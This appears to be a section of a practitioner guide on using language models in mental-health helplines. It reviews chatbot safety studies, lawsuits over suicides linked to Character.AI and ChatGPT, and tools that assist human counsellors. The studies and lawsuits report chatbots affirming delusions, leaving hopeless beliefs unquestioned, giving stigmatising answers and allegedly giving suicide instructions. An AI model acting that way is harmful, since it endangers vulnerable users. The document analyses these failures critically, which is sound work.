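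Slingshot tested its own product and chose the benchmarks, so it would be unwise to buy Ash based on this test. Still, the 42% is a useful warning about indirect questions, because ChatGPT 5.2 passed the direct ones. The gap between 42% and the fractions of a percent in the JMIR audit has a lot to do with the test messages. Slingshot's were meant to be hard, while the audit's came from ordinary mental-health datasets. A harm rate means little unless the vendor also discloses the messages it used.

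### Delusions, hopelessness and stigma

Good listeners reflect back what they hear, which helps when someone is sad but can do harm when the person believes something false. One of Moore and colleagues' test messages came from an imaginary client convinced he was dead. All the general models invited him to say more, but none told him he was alive. Noni, a chatbot on the support platform 7 Cups, sympathised with his difficult feelings "after passing away".

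GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to messages about delusions only about 45% of the time, compared with around 80% of the time for suicidal thoughts and nearly all the time for mania. The larger models did no better overall than smaller ones of the same generation.

Chatbots show the same habit less obviously when a user expresses hopelessness. In one of Iftikhar and colleagues' simulated sessions, a client said she felt her father wished she had never been born, and that she was a burden. The model replied that this was a heavy burden to bear, and never questioned the belief. All three psychologists thought the reply made things worse. The woman who wrote at one in the morning that nobody would notice if she wasn't here could easily get a similar reply, which would sound kind but leave her belief unquestioned.

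To test for stigma, Moore and colleagues borrowed a method from US attitude surveys. They gave models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Most models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards those with depression, and none showed stigma towards people with daily troubles.

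Chatbots don't choose colleagues, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's survey answers may not predict how it treats a client. The peer counsellors' experience is closer to practice. One found that the software flagged accounts of abuse when the perpetrator was a woman but not when he was a man. Another described a user who worried about her role in the family and received advice about independence and personal boundaries. Each problem comes from a single report, but a commissioner can check for both by changing one detail in a test message and comparing the replies.

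### Long conversations, dependence and updates

A model bases each reply on the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, most of that text consists of messages reflecting the user's mood and the model's own earlier replies, and one sympathetic but mistaken reply can influence the tone of those that follow.

This is plausible, but the one experimental result here suggests the opposite. Moore and colleagues also placed their test messages after 50, 100 or more turns of real therapy transcripts, and the replies improved slightly. The transcripts may have helped by giving the model a human therapist's example to follow. A user's three-month conversation with a chatbot contains only the chatbot's own example. The JMIR audit didn't test the effect of long conversations, because its models received each message without any history. Until someone tests long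 chatbot conversations, operators should assume that a safeguard that works on the first message may not work on the five-hundredth.

Dependence also takes time to develop, so short tests miss it. The practitioners in Iftikhar and colleagues' study objected to phrases such as "I see you" and "dear friend" because a program has no feelings to share and users may come to treat it as a true companion. This is professional judgement, as the researchers did not follow users to see how they fared. Moore and colleagues cite interviews in which users found a chatbot's unconditional approval almost addictive and felt they spent too much time with it. They also cite a survey of more than a thousand users of Replika, a companion chatbot, some of whom said it had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Banning all warmth would probably lose some of that benefit.

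Updates are a problem mainly for organisations that build on another company's model, because the supplier may replace the model after they have tested their chatbot. The new model may respond differently to suicidal messages. In the JMIR audit, about 27% of gpt-4o-mini's replies to such messages received a middling score, often because they were stock apologies. Replies from gpt-5-nano more often included helpline numbers for the user's region and simple calming techniques. This was an improvement, but a later update could make replies worse.

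A company can also change a chatbot's rules without changing the model. After the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, the company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s and, a month later, relaxed other mental-health restrictions, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. An organisation that relied on ChatGPT would have had to retest it after each change.

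### Nobody to hand over to

A chatbot that recognises a crisis also needs to direct the user to a specific source of help. In another of the simulated sessions, a client wrote that days like this felt lonely and too depressing. The model apologised, said it could not provide the help she needed and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person, but it named no service. One psychologist pointed out that the client was already distressed about rejection, and that the chatbot's reply was another rejection. She needed the number of a crisis line and a kind explanation of what the chatbot could not do. A second psychologist said the best outcome would have been a direct handover to someone with more training.

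Filters and refusals (see "Setting limits on what the model may say and do") can prevent a harmful answer, but they leave the user with only a refusal. A volunteer who can't handle a conversation alone can at least stay in it while a supervisor joins.

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. Iftikhar and colleagues recount that the association soon suspended Tessa because it had encouraged unhealthy eating behaviours. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder.

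The case is more useful for learning about replacing a helpline than about language models, since Tessa's designers built it as a scripted chatbot. The charity had replaced its staff with Tessa, so it could not simply go back to its old service when it switched the chatbot off. If a tool for helpers gives bad advice, the organisation can turn it off and the helpers can carry on answering, provided they have kept their skills. Anyone who wants to replace people with a chatbot should therefore keep the human service running until the chatbot has a long record with real users, and budget for both.

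### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Lawsuits can reveal real conversations that went on for weeks or months, which the tests don't include. But a complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiffs choose which messages to quote.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life that February, and she alleged that a chatbot had pushed him to it. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

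The settlement terms are not public, and the agreements still needed judges' approval when they were announced, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court had decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

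The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, brought the first of the OpenAI death cases to attract wide attention. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide and that OpenAI failed to warn of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and says the family quoted his chats selectively. It also says he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

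In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together under one judge. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of these, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 the number of cases had grown to 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a local news site.

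That family's son, Mathias Habib, was 15. His parents allege that at about two in the morning on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) quotes his mother: "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up." If the account is accurate, the chatbot had no one to hand the conversation over to, and a better-worded reply would not have been enough.

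In another case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusional belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a related case under way in a state court was not enough reason to dismiss or pause this one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling was about whether the two cases overlapped and made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

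Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states could win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

The main dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product, which would expose OpenAI to strict product liability, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Garcia's case offers limited guidance because accounts of it differ. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the Florida court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' point of view, says the question remained open. On 1 December 2026, KQED's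 *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* said the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI is also resisting a duty to warn in separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada. In November 2026, it told a federal court that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn authorities of a patient's credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

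### Objections to this evidence

One objection is that scripted messages don't resemble real use. Moore and colleagues concede that their messages may have seemed out of place in the middle of therapy transcripts. Real conversations also contain context that could help a model understand an ambiguous question, or mislead it further.

Slingshot's report also examined 20,000 real conversations with its chatbot Ash. A judging model flagged 800 as high-risk, and Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of those. Clinicians read the remaining 344 and found 80 that were truly high-risk, but Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of them. Slingshot therefore counts 3 failures in 800, or 0.38%.

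That is more encouraging about Ash's replies than about its detector. Even if all 456 of its alerts were correct, the detector missed 80 of 536 high-risk conversations, or 15%. An operator who relied on the alerts to call in a clinician would have missed them too. The 19,200 conversations that the judging model did not flag may also include dangerous ones.

The lawsuits have a different weakness. Thirty-three cases can't be turned into a risk per user, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended safely or how many deaths never led to a lawsuit. Among the many ChatGPT users already at risk, some would die even if the chatbot did nothing wrong. Designers can still use the cases by rerunning the alleged sequence of events on a new system, without waiting for a verdict.

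Clinicians also miss suicide risk. MindSite News cites an older estimate that about half of those who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, and notes that most of those who die had denied suicidal intent when asked. A chatbot that misses a concealed risk may do no worse than a clinician.

The fairest comparison gives people and models the same cases. Moore and colleagues gave their test messages to 16 human therapists, who responded appropriately 93% of the time, significantly more often than any of the models. Even the best models did so less than 80% of the time. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be smaller now.

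Therapists are not volunteers, though, and a helpline needs to know how its own helpers would do. Moore and colleagues cite a closer comparison, earlier work by Iftikhar's group that tested models against peer counsellors. The models followed CBT guidelines more closely but were worse at showing empathy and understanding the client's culture. A helper tool might combine the strengths of both, as long as the helper catches the model's errors (see "Making sure the helper really checks the model").

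## Choosing what the model does for the helper

What the helper has to check depends on whether the model gives hints, drafts replies, looks things up or writes summaries. A helper can easily check a phone number against a list, but will find it much harder to notice that a warm sentence is badly judged.

Researchers have tried hints in two randomised trials and drafts in a very large live service. They mostly measured how helpers write and what helpers think of the tool. None of them tracked how the people seeking help fared.

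### Hints that change a sentence

Most supporters on TalkLife, a large online peer-support platform, have not been trained to respond to someone in distress. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested a tool called HAILEY that helps supporters rework a reply they have started. If a supporter clicks on a prompt offering help above the text box, HAILEY uses the original post and the unfinished reply to suggest sentences to insert or substitute for existing ones.

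In the paper's example, someone writes that their job is getting more stressful by the day, and the supporter types "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either change with a click, edit it, ignore it or ask for other suggestions. Dropping "Don't worry!" clearly improves the reply. The question about the boss is closer to advice than to empathy, so the supporter has to decide whether it suits the person.

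The trial took place in 2021 with 300 TalkLife supporters, of whom 139 were randomly assigned to use HAILEY and 161 to write alone. Everyone had a short lesson in empathy, then replied to ten real posts away from the live platform.

A program that rates empathy from 0 to 6 gave the replies written with HAILEY an average of 1.77, compared with 1.48 for the others. That is 20% higher, but only by about 0.3 of a point, and both averages are low. When other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups, they preferred the HAILEY group's 47% of the time and the other group's 37%, and rated the rest as equal.

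Supporters who said afterwards that they had found the writing hard gained the most. They averaged 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it, while everyone else averaged 1.79 and 1.60. This comparison is not quite fair, because HAILEY may have changed who found the writing hard. But people who had said beforehand that they had no experience of peer support also gained more. Their scores were 34% higher with HAILEY, compared with 13% for those with experience.

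Few supporters relied entirely on HAILEY. Among the 116 whose habits fitted a single pattern, 22% never asked it for help, and under 3% always asked and always used its suggestions. Those who never asked wrote the least empathic replies, though they may also have been the least interested in the exercise. One objection was that HAILEY's suggestions assumed the supporter had been through the same problem as the person posting. A supporter who had not could tell a distressed stranger something untrue by accepting such a suggestion without thinking.

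HAILEY's results don't apply to a crisis line. The researchers used a list of word patterns to remove posts about suicide and self-harm before the trial, but at least one post with deliberately misspelled self-harm content got through. They also measured only the empathy expressed in the replies, as rated by readers or software. The people who wrote the posts never judged the replies, so the trial can't show whether they would have felt better understood.

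In a side test, 30 participants could get an empathy score for their reply but no suggested wording. The results were mixed, and participants found the score harder to act on. This is weak evidence for showing helpers how to change a sentence rather than only telling them it could be better.

### Hints on a suicide-prevention helpline

A suicide-prevention helpline can't filter out the messages that Sharma and colleagues removed. Counsellors at 113 Suicide Prevention, the national Dutch helpline, had said that harder chats take longer to answer and can lead to writer's block. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021) describes a program designed to help them by finding similar moments in earlier chats. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*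 (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an improved version in live chats.

The program retrieves suggestions from past chats instead of writing its own. When a counsellor asks for help, it converts the recent messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then looks for the closest matches among 91,252 possible suggestions. These come from 3,816 chats, all of which help-seekers had rated positively. The counsellor sees the five closest matches, each with the three messages that led up to it. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the ideas into their own words.

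Every suggestion therefore comes from a real chat, which avoids the invented facts a language model can produce. But a chat that the help-seeker rated well can still contain a poor reply, and a reply that suited one person may not suit another. The program found good matches most easily for short messages and common situations. It had more trouble with long or very personal messages, which may be the ones a counsellor most needs help with.

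After each shift, counsellors rated from 1 to 10 how well they had been able to handle difficult situations. Those with the tool averaged 7.5 and those without it 7.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for 74 counsellors and got 48, who filled in 167 questionnaires, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. It also measured only the counsellors' confidence, which can be low even after a chat they handled well.

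The record of how counsellors used the tool is more informative. They asked for suggestions 152 times, not counting greetings and goodbyes, but only 64 of these requests were well timed. In many of the others, the counsellor had already replied or the help-seeker was still writing. Two researchers judged that the tool gave usable information in response to 53 of the 64 well-timed requests (83%). Counsellors copied the suggestion in 15 of those 53 cases, borrowed parts of it in 21 and wrote something else in 17.

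The tool did not noticeably slow counsellors' replies. They took an average of 44 seconds to reply in chats where they used it and 47 seconds in other chats, again a difference that chance could explain. Chats where they used it were longer, at 66 minutes compared with 52. Those may have been harder chats, but a longer chat also gives a counsellor more opportunities to open the tool.

Salmi and colleagues suggest having the tool open by itself when a counsellor has done nothing for a while. That might fix the timing, but a counsellor who has stopped typing may be thinking carefully about what to say to a suicidal person. A helpline should test this in practice chats before using it live.

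### Complete drafts on a crisis line

A counsellor who is answering three people at once may want the model to write the whole message. By far the largest study of model-written drafts is *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). It followed a free WhatsApp crisis hotline in India through its first seven months with a drafting tool, from March to October 2025. One author works for the Vandrevala Foundation in India.

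Counsellors can ask for a draft at any point in a chat. The draft appears in a separate panel, and they can edit, send or discard it. The hotline gave the tool to more than 200 counsellors, who have used it in more than 200,000 conversations. The researchers surveyed 56 counsellors, interviewed 20, sat in on eight live sessions and analysed how 108 counsellors edited 27,778 messages.

In the survey, 98% of counsellors called it helpful, 84% said it helped them frame their sentences, 80% said it made them more efficient and 79% said it reduced their stress. Some interviewees said it had caught things they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband.

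These figures probably make the tool look slightly better than it is. The survey covered only people who had used it for at least a month, so it missed anyone who gave up sooner. The question about helpfulness also offered three favourable answers and only two unfavourable ones. 82% of respondents had a postgraduate degree in psychology, which very few helpline volunteers have. People with that background may be better at spotting a poor draft, so a service staffed by newly trained volunteers can't assume its helpers would use the tool as skilfully.

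When counsellors rewrote a draft, they mostly cut things. They removed a question in 55% of the edited messages, removed a sympathetic phrase in 33% and reworded a question in 26%. They made the message more specific in 17% and added sympathy in only 7%. An edit could fall into more than one category. A language model categorised the edits, and the researchers checked a sample.

In the live sessions, some counsellors cut or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. They also cut a lot of sympathy, which is more surprising because empathetic wording was the benefit counsellors mentioned most often in their own words. But repetition was the most common complaint, at 23%, and sympathetic phrases lose their effect when repeated. Others said the tool moved on to coping techniques too soon.

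An auditor would also want to know which questions counsellors removed. Removing a question can be part of listening well, but it can also mean that nobody asks about suicide. The edit categories don't separate these cases.

The study doesn't show how often counsellors accept drafts. The researchers excluded 70.5% of the 94,209 messages before analysing the edits, and that group includes both drafts that counsellors rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged. The share sent almost unchanged could be anything up to 70.5%. From the first day, a service that introduces a drafting tool should count rejected drafts and almost unchanged drafts separately, because a high rate of unchanged drafts may be an early sign that helpers have stopped checking.

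Views on safety varied with experience:

| Experience | Respondents | Agreed that the tool helps keep clients safe | Agreed that it improved their own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 20 | 45% | 75% |
| 6 to 12 months | 13 | 85% | 77% |
| 1 to 3 years | 16 | 75% | 63% |
| Over 3 years | 7 | 86% | 57% |

One newcomer, who dealt with one client at a time, said that in a high-risk case they could write a better reply themselves instead of waiting for the tool. A counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often handled up to three chats at once, valued its suggestions for extra safety checks. Workload may explain part of the difference, and the groups are very small. Counsellors also disagreed about how helpful the tool was in the most serious cases. In the survey, 20% said it was most helpful in cases involving suicide or self-injury, and 14% said it was least helpful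 there.

More than half of the 20 interviewees worried about losing skills. One feared being unprepared for a later move to phone calls. Nearly all were concerned about authenticity, and one said of the edited drafts, "They're still not my sentences." Many used the tool less after clients asked whether they were talking to an AI (see "Telling users about the AI and asking their consent").

Pham and colleagues did not measure whether clients felt better, felt safer or stayed in the conversation longer. They say earlier work at the same hotline found that the tool improved counselling on 23 measures of quality, but they give no reference, so a reader can't tell what the measures were, who scored them or whether there was a fair comparison group. A commissioner should ask them for the study before giving the claim any weight.

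Several authors have ties to health or technology companies. Swaminathan, one of the three lead authors, works for Benchmark Health and owns shares in it and two other health companies, and another author works for Microsoft. Even so, the paper's conclusion warns that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts may favour efficiency over real engagement with the client. It suggests limiting the number of drafts in each conversation, allowing them only at certain stages, or offering parts of a message, such as an empathetic phrase or a safety warning.

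### Whether less experienced helpers gain most

HAILEY helped inexperienced supporters most, and a study of health workers in Nigeria suggests a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 36 licensed workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions from patients, first without a language model and then with ChatGPT-3.5. The workers were 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers, who have less formal clinical training. The questions were about pregnancy, newborn babies, family planning and sexually transmitted infections, so the study is only indirect evidence about mental-health support.

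Four clinicians rated the answers without knowing which ones involved ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the median score rose from 3 to 4 out of 5 for both empathy and completeness. For accuracy and safety, the median was 4 with or without ChatGPT, although the ratings as a whole were somewhat higher with it. Eight women who were members of a digital health service then compared pairs of answers. They found the ChatGPT-aided answer more caring in 75% of comparisons when community workers wrote the answers, but in only 52% when doctors and nurses did.

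Some of the improvement may have other causes. Every worker answered alone first, so having already seen the questions also helped them on the second attempt. The aided answers were 60% longer, and raters may prefer longer answers, though a patient with little schooling may not. Most workers pasted the questions into ChatGPT word for word, and the study didn't compare their answers with ChatGPT's own, so we can't tell what the workers added. The study was also part of a wider effort by mDoc, a digital health organisation in Lagos, to build language models into its care.

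The community workers gained the most from ChatGPT and also disagreed with it the least. When asked whether they sometimes disagreed with its answers, they gave a median rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for doctors and nurses. They may have found less to correct, but they may also have been less able to spot its mistakes. A service that gives a tool to its newest helpers because they have the most to gain should therefore check their conversations most closely (see "Making sure the helper really checks the model").

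The newest counsellors in the Indian survey also distinguished better wording from safety. Most said the drafts improved their skills, but fewer than half thought the tool helped keep clients safe.

### Practice and feedback before a shift

A model can also help a novice improve before they talk with a user. Practice with a simulated client, such as Sim and Choo's, may not be enough by itself, because a trainee who makes the same mistake with ten simulated clients may only get more used to it.

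Stanford HAI's *Using AI To Train Peer Counselors* (2024) describes a model that gives novice counsellors feedback on their replies. Researchers worked with three psychotherapists to decide what useful feedback contains. For each reply, the model explains what the counsellor should aim for at that point in the conversation, suggests what to improve and gives an example of a better reply. It can also praise a reply that needs no change.

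The researchers trained the model on feedback about 400 emotional-support conversations. GPT-4 drafted each comment, and two experts made the final edits. Before giving feedback, the model checks whether its suggestion meets the goal it has just set. This should catch some poor advice, but if the model has misinterpreted the client, the same error will probably affect the check.

Experts who reviewed the model's feedback considered it valuable for coaching people with little formal training. The researchers intend the model for organisations with too few instructors, and say it isn't a replacement for supervision. The experts' approval shows that the feedback reads well, but not that trainees improve.

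Two other studies tested practice and feedback on counsellors themselves. *Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied peer counsellors, and *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Orney and colleagues, 2025) was a randomised study with more than 90 novices. Pham and colleagues cite both as evidence that AI can support and improve counsellors' skills, and suggest practice with simulated clients as one way to prevent deskilling.

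A commissioner should ask the vendor of any training tool for a randomised comparison of that kind, in which trainees work without the tool at the end. Trainees' own impressions are a poor substitute. In the HAILEY trial, 70% of participants who had the tool said they felt more confident at giving support, after a study that averaged about 20 minutes. A new volunteer who feels more confident but is no more capable may call a supervisor too late.

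### Looking up services from a vetted list

People who contact a peer service often need housing, money or an identity document as well as someone to talk to. A helper who suggests a shelter that has closed wastes the person's time, and some people won't ask again. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues) describes a look-up tool built with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, whose staff have been through mental-health or substance-use problems themselves.

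The peer worker types in the person's situation. A language model picks out what the person needs, and the software matches those needs with a database of more than 1,300 services that the organisation's workers have vetted. For government benefits, the model only extracts facts such as age, income and savings. Formulas based on the official rules then calculate whether the person is likely to be eligible. The tool also proposes goals, breaks them into steps and suggests follow-up questions.

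This division of work is sensible because the model is good at interpreting loosely worded requests, and the facts come from sources that the organisation can correct. If a benefit rule changes, someone can update the formula without retraining the model.

The researchers compared PeerCoPilot with GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, on two invented cases. PeerCoPilot gave contact details for every service it suggested, while GPT-4o mini did so for 56%. The organisation's workers had verified 92% of PeerCoPilot's suggestions and 48% of GPT-4o mini's. PeerCoPilot gave no bad links, compared with 11% for GPT-4o mini.

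Two experts rated PeerCoPilot's suggestions higher than the alternative's for the case about physical health (4.5 compared with 4.1 out of 5), but lower for the case about housing (3.7 compared with 4.4). The database had fewer housing services. Before buying such a tool, an organization should list the needs its users raise most often and count the database entries for each. It also needs to assign someone to keep the database up to date, and the tool should mark any suggestion that isn't in it.

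The evidence on use is limited but encouraging. All nine peer workers in an on-site test were willing to use PeerCoPilot, although some found its answers too wordy to read quickly. In a small pilot, workers finished wellness plans 10% faster with the tool. Between five and ten peer workers were using it at the time of the paper.

A vetted list doesn't settle every concern. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops at the same organisation, where 16 peer specialists and 10 service users discussed a similar tool with the help of comic strips. Participants worried that generic answers would miss local knowledge, which a local database can partly fix. They also had worries that a better database would not address. The tool could damage trust between the peer worker and the service user, and automation could weaken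 the authority of lived experience and erode peer workers' skills over time. Having the peer worker and service user look things up together may help, because both can then see where a suggestion comes from and reject it.

### Summaries and case notes

In the Dutch trial, counsellors often opened the tool just after a colleague had passed them a chat. Salmi and colleagues thought the counsellors might have been testing the tool or might have wanted a summary of the chat. Helpline counsellors also need a summary at the end of a conversation, because they have to record what happened.

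Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a summary feature in Aselo, the organisation's contact-centre software for helplines. When a conversation ends, the counsellor clicks once and gets a three-paragraph summary to edit. During the test period, counsellors rated about 60% of the summaries and called 81% of those very accurate. They therefore rated just under half of all summaries very accurate, and their opinion of the roughly 40% they didn't rate is unknown.

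Counsellors who used the feature were more likely to finish their notes within 30 seconds and less likely to take between two minutes and an hour. These results come from the developer, Tech Matters, which calls the effect small but statistically significant. OpenAI supplied free credits for the work. Counsellors also left many summaries largely unchanged, which may mean that the summaries were good or that busy counsellors didn't read them closely.

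The summaries that counsellors marked as inaccurate were usually of very short conversations. Three paragraphs about a chat of a few lines made no sense, so the developers made the next version account for length. A counsellor who has just finished the chat can easily notice a detail that the model invented. Omissions are harder to notice, and a supervisor who reads only the summary cannot detect them. Before a handover, the helper should therefore check that the summary includes everything the user said about suicide or self-harm, preferably in the user's own words.

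Tech Matters also tested a model that it expected would save counsellors effort by choosing up to three issue categories for each conversation, from a list that ran to 163 categories at one helpline. At two of three helplines, the model did better on old transcripts than always picking the three most common categories. But counsellors said the long list didn't overwhelm them, because they mostly used a few familiar categories. They had more trouble remembering how similar labels differed. Tech Matters could have learned this with less work by asking them before it built the model. It put the feature on hold and began redesigning the categories with the helplines.

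A team in Nuremberg built a more ambitious set of tools, called CAIA, for counselling by email. It summarises each message, lists the client's goals and circumstances, and draws a map of the people in their life. It also suggests hypotheses about family dynamics and next steps for the counsellor. Beside many of the summary points is a symbol that the counsellor can click to see the supporting passage in the client's email. Any service that buys a summary tool should ask for this feature, because it lets counsellors check a point in seconds.

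*CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) tested CAIA for four weeks with 34 professional counsellors, while 13 trained students played the clients. The counsellors opened its next-step suggestions 190 times and its hypotheses 178 times, more than any of the summaries. They may not have found every panel they opened useful, and the researchers had asked them to explore the tools. Still, an organisation that buys a system for clerical work may find its staff using it mainly for clinical ideas, which need a different kind of checking.

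Counsellors moved back and forth between the hypotheses and the overview of the client's circumstances more often than their general browsing would explain. They may have been checking the model's theories against the facts, though the model had also written the overview. During development, when the model could draw on counselling literature, it sometimes included people who didn't exist in the map of relationships, so the team cut off its access to those texts.

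Even a six-word summary of a client's email can affect safety. Clients often title their emails "Help" or "Problem", which makes it hard for a counsellor to see which are urgent. In *From "Help" to Helpful*, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) had eleven models write subject lines for 23 invented email threads in German. In one example, a parent writes about a daughter's self-harm. A good subject line mentions the self-harm and the parent's helplessness, while a poor one is just "Problem with Child". Models with extra training in German consistently did better than the versions without it.

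If counsellors answer the most urgent-looking emails first, a vague subject line could make that parent wait longer. CAIA shows the model's subject line beside the client's own, which is a good precaution. A service should also check the full text of every email for risk, whatever its subject line (see "Detecting suicide risk and passing it to a person").

### Comparing the forms of help

Vetted look-up and summaries are a good starting point for a service that has none of these tools, because helpers can check both against something they already have, such as a list of services or their own memory of the conversation. Practice with feedback can start at the same time, as long as a person still decides when a trainee is ready.

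Hints inside the conversation are a reasonable next step, since the helper still writes the replies and the Dutch trial found no sign that hints slowed them down. Complete drafts need a stronger reason, such as a queue so long that users give up. A service that uses drafts could turn them off for new helpers once suicide comes up. It would probably lose little, because fewer than half of the newest counsellors in India thought the tool helped with safety. This order is a judgement about risk, because none of these studies compared hints with drafts directly.

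| Form of help | Evidence so far | What the helper still does | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Sharma and colleagues: empathy 1.77 compared with 1.48, without crisis posts. Salmi and colleagues: no gain in confidence on a suicide-prevention line | Writes the message | No measurable delay in the Dutch trial | Suggestions that come at the wrong moment or are untrue of the helper |
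| Drafts | Pham and colleagues: most counsellors report less stress and more efficiency; no client outcomes | Checks and edits a finished message | Not measured; counsellors report faster replies, but some delays in severe cases | Automation bias, deskilling and repetitive sympathy |
| Practice and feedback | Stanford HAI: experts valued the feedback; novices' unaided skill is the result to ask for | Holds the whole conversation unaided | None for the user | Bad habits and false confidence |
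| Vetted look-up | Mo and colleagues: 92% verified suggestions compared with 48%, on two cases | Chooses a service and explains it | Wellness plans 10% faster in a small pilot | Gaps in the list and outdated entries |
| Summaries | Tech Matters: 81% of rated summaries very accurate, by the developer's account | Corrects the summary before filing it or handing over | None during the chat; slightly less time afterwards | A missing sign of risk that misleads the next reader |

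## Making sure the helper really checks the model

Every tool in the previous section leaves the last decision to a helper. This protects the user only if the helper notices when the model is wrong and has the time and authority to change the message. The record of an approved message looks the same whether a volunteer read the draft carefully or pressed "send" without reading it.

### How the check fails

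| Failure | How it happens | What an auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Most drafts are good, so the helper stops expecting a bad one | Drafts sent unchanged within a few seconds |
| Haste | Several users are waiting at once | More unchanged drafts when more chats are open |
| Too little training | The helper doesn't know what a good reply would contain | Edits that improve the style but leave the fault |
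| Deskilling | The helper rarely writes a reply unaided | Worse replies when the tool is off |
| Lost information | The model receives only part of the story, or the helper overlooks the useful part of its answer | Suggestions that ignore something the user has already said |
| Responsibility without control | The service blames the helper for a fault they had no realistic chance of catching | Incident reports that stop at "the counsellor approved it" |
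| Unofficial tools | Helpers consult a general chatbot on their own | Nothing in the logs, so the service has to ask |

A service can have these problems without buying a tool, because its helpers may use one unofficially. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a text helpline. Some used ChatGPT for proofreading, and others to find out how to respond to a particular kind of crisis. One would ask it how to solve a problem, pick one or two of its points, summarise them and add an idea of their own. This volunteer was checking the model, in a way, but only against their own opinion. The helpline has material that experts have vetted, and ChatGPT's answer may not agree with it.

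Another volunteer pasted excerpts from real chats into ChatGPT, which also raises privacy problems (see "Protecting what users disclose"). A helpline should ask its volunteers whether they already use tools like ChatGPT before comparing a new tool with its current service, because some "unaided" replies may already contain a model's advice.

Helpers don't accept everything a model offers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of models that draft replies to patients' messages. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they could be sent. But unlike a new volunteer on a crisis line, clinicians know the subject and have time to check a draft, because patients who write through a portal don't expect an answer within a minute.

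### How many faults the helper has to catch

Suppose a share *p* of the model's drafts contains a serious fault, and the helper catches a share *c* of those. The share of messages that reach users with a serious fault is then *p*(1 − *c*).

The numbers in this example are invented. Let 2% of drafts have a serious fault, and suppose that helpers who write without the tool send a seriously faulty message 1% of the time. In 10,000 messages, unaided helpers would send 100 faulty ones. With drafts, the result depends on the catch rate:

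| Share of faults caught (*c*) | Faulty share that reaches users | Faulty messages in 10,000 | Compared with unaided helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 20 | 80 fewer |
| 50% | 1.0% | 100 | The same |
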